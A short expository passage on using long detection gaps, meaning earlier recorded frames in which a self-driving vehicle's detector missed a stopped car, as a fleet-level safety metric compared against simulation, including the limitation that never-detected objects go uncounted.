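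Long detection gaps are a more direct indicator. When the vehicle detects a stopped car only at close range, the manufacturer can go back through the recording and count the earlier frames in which the detector missed it. Such gaps should be far more common than collisions, so a fleet could measure them within weeks and compare them with those in the simulator. The count would omit any object the vehicle never detected, unless another sensor or a person reviewing the recording found it.
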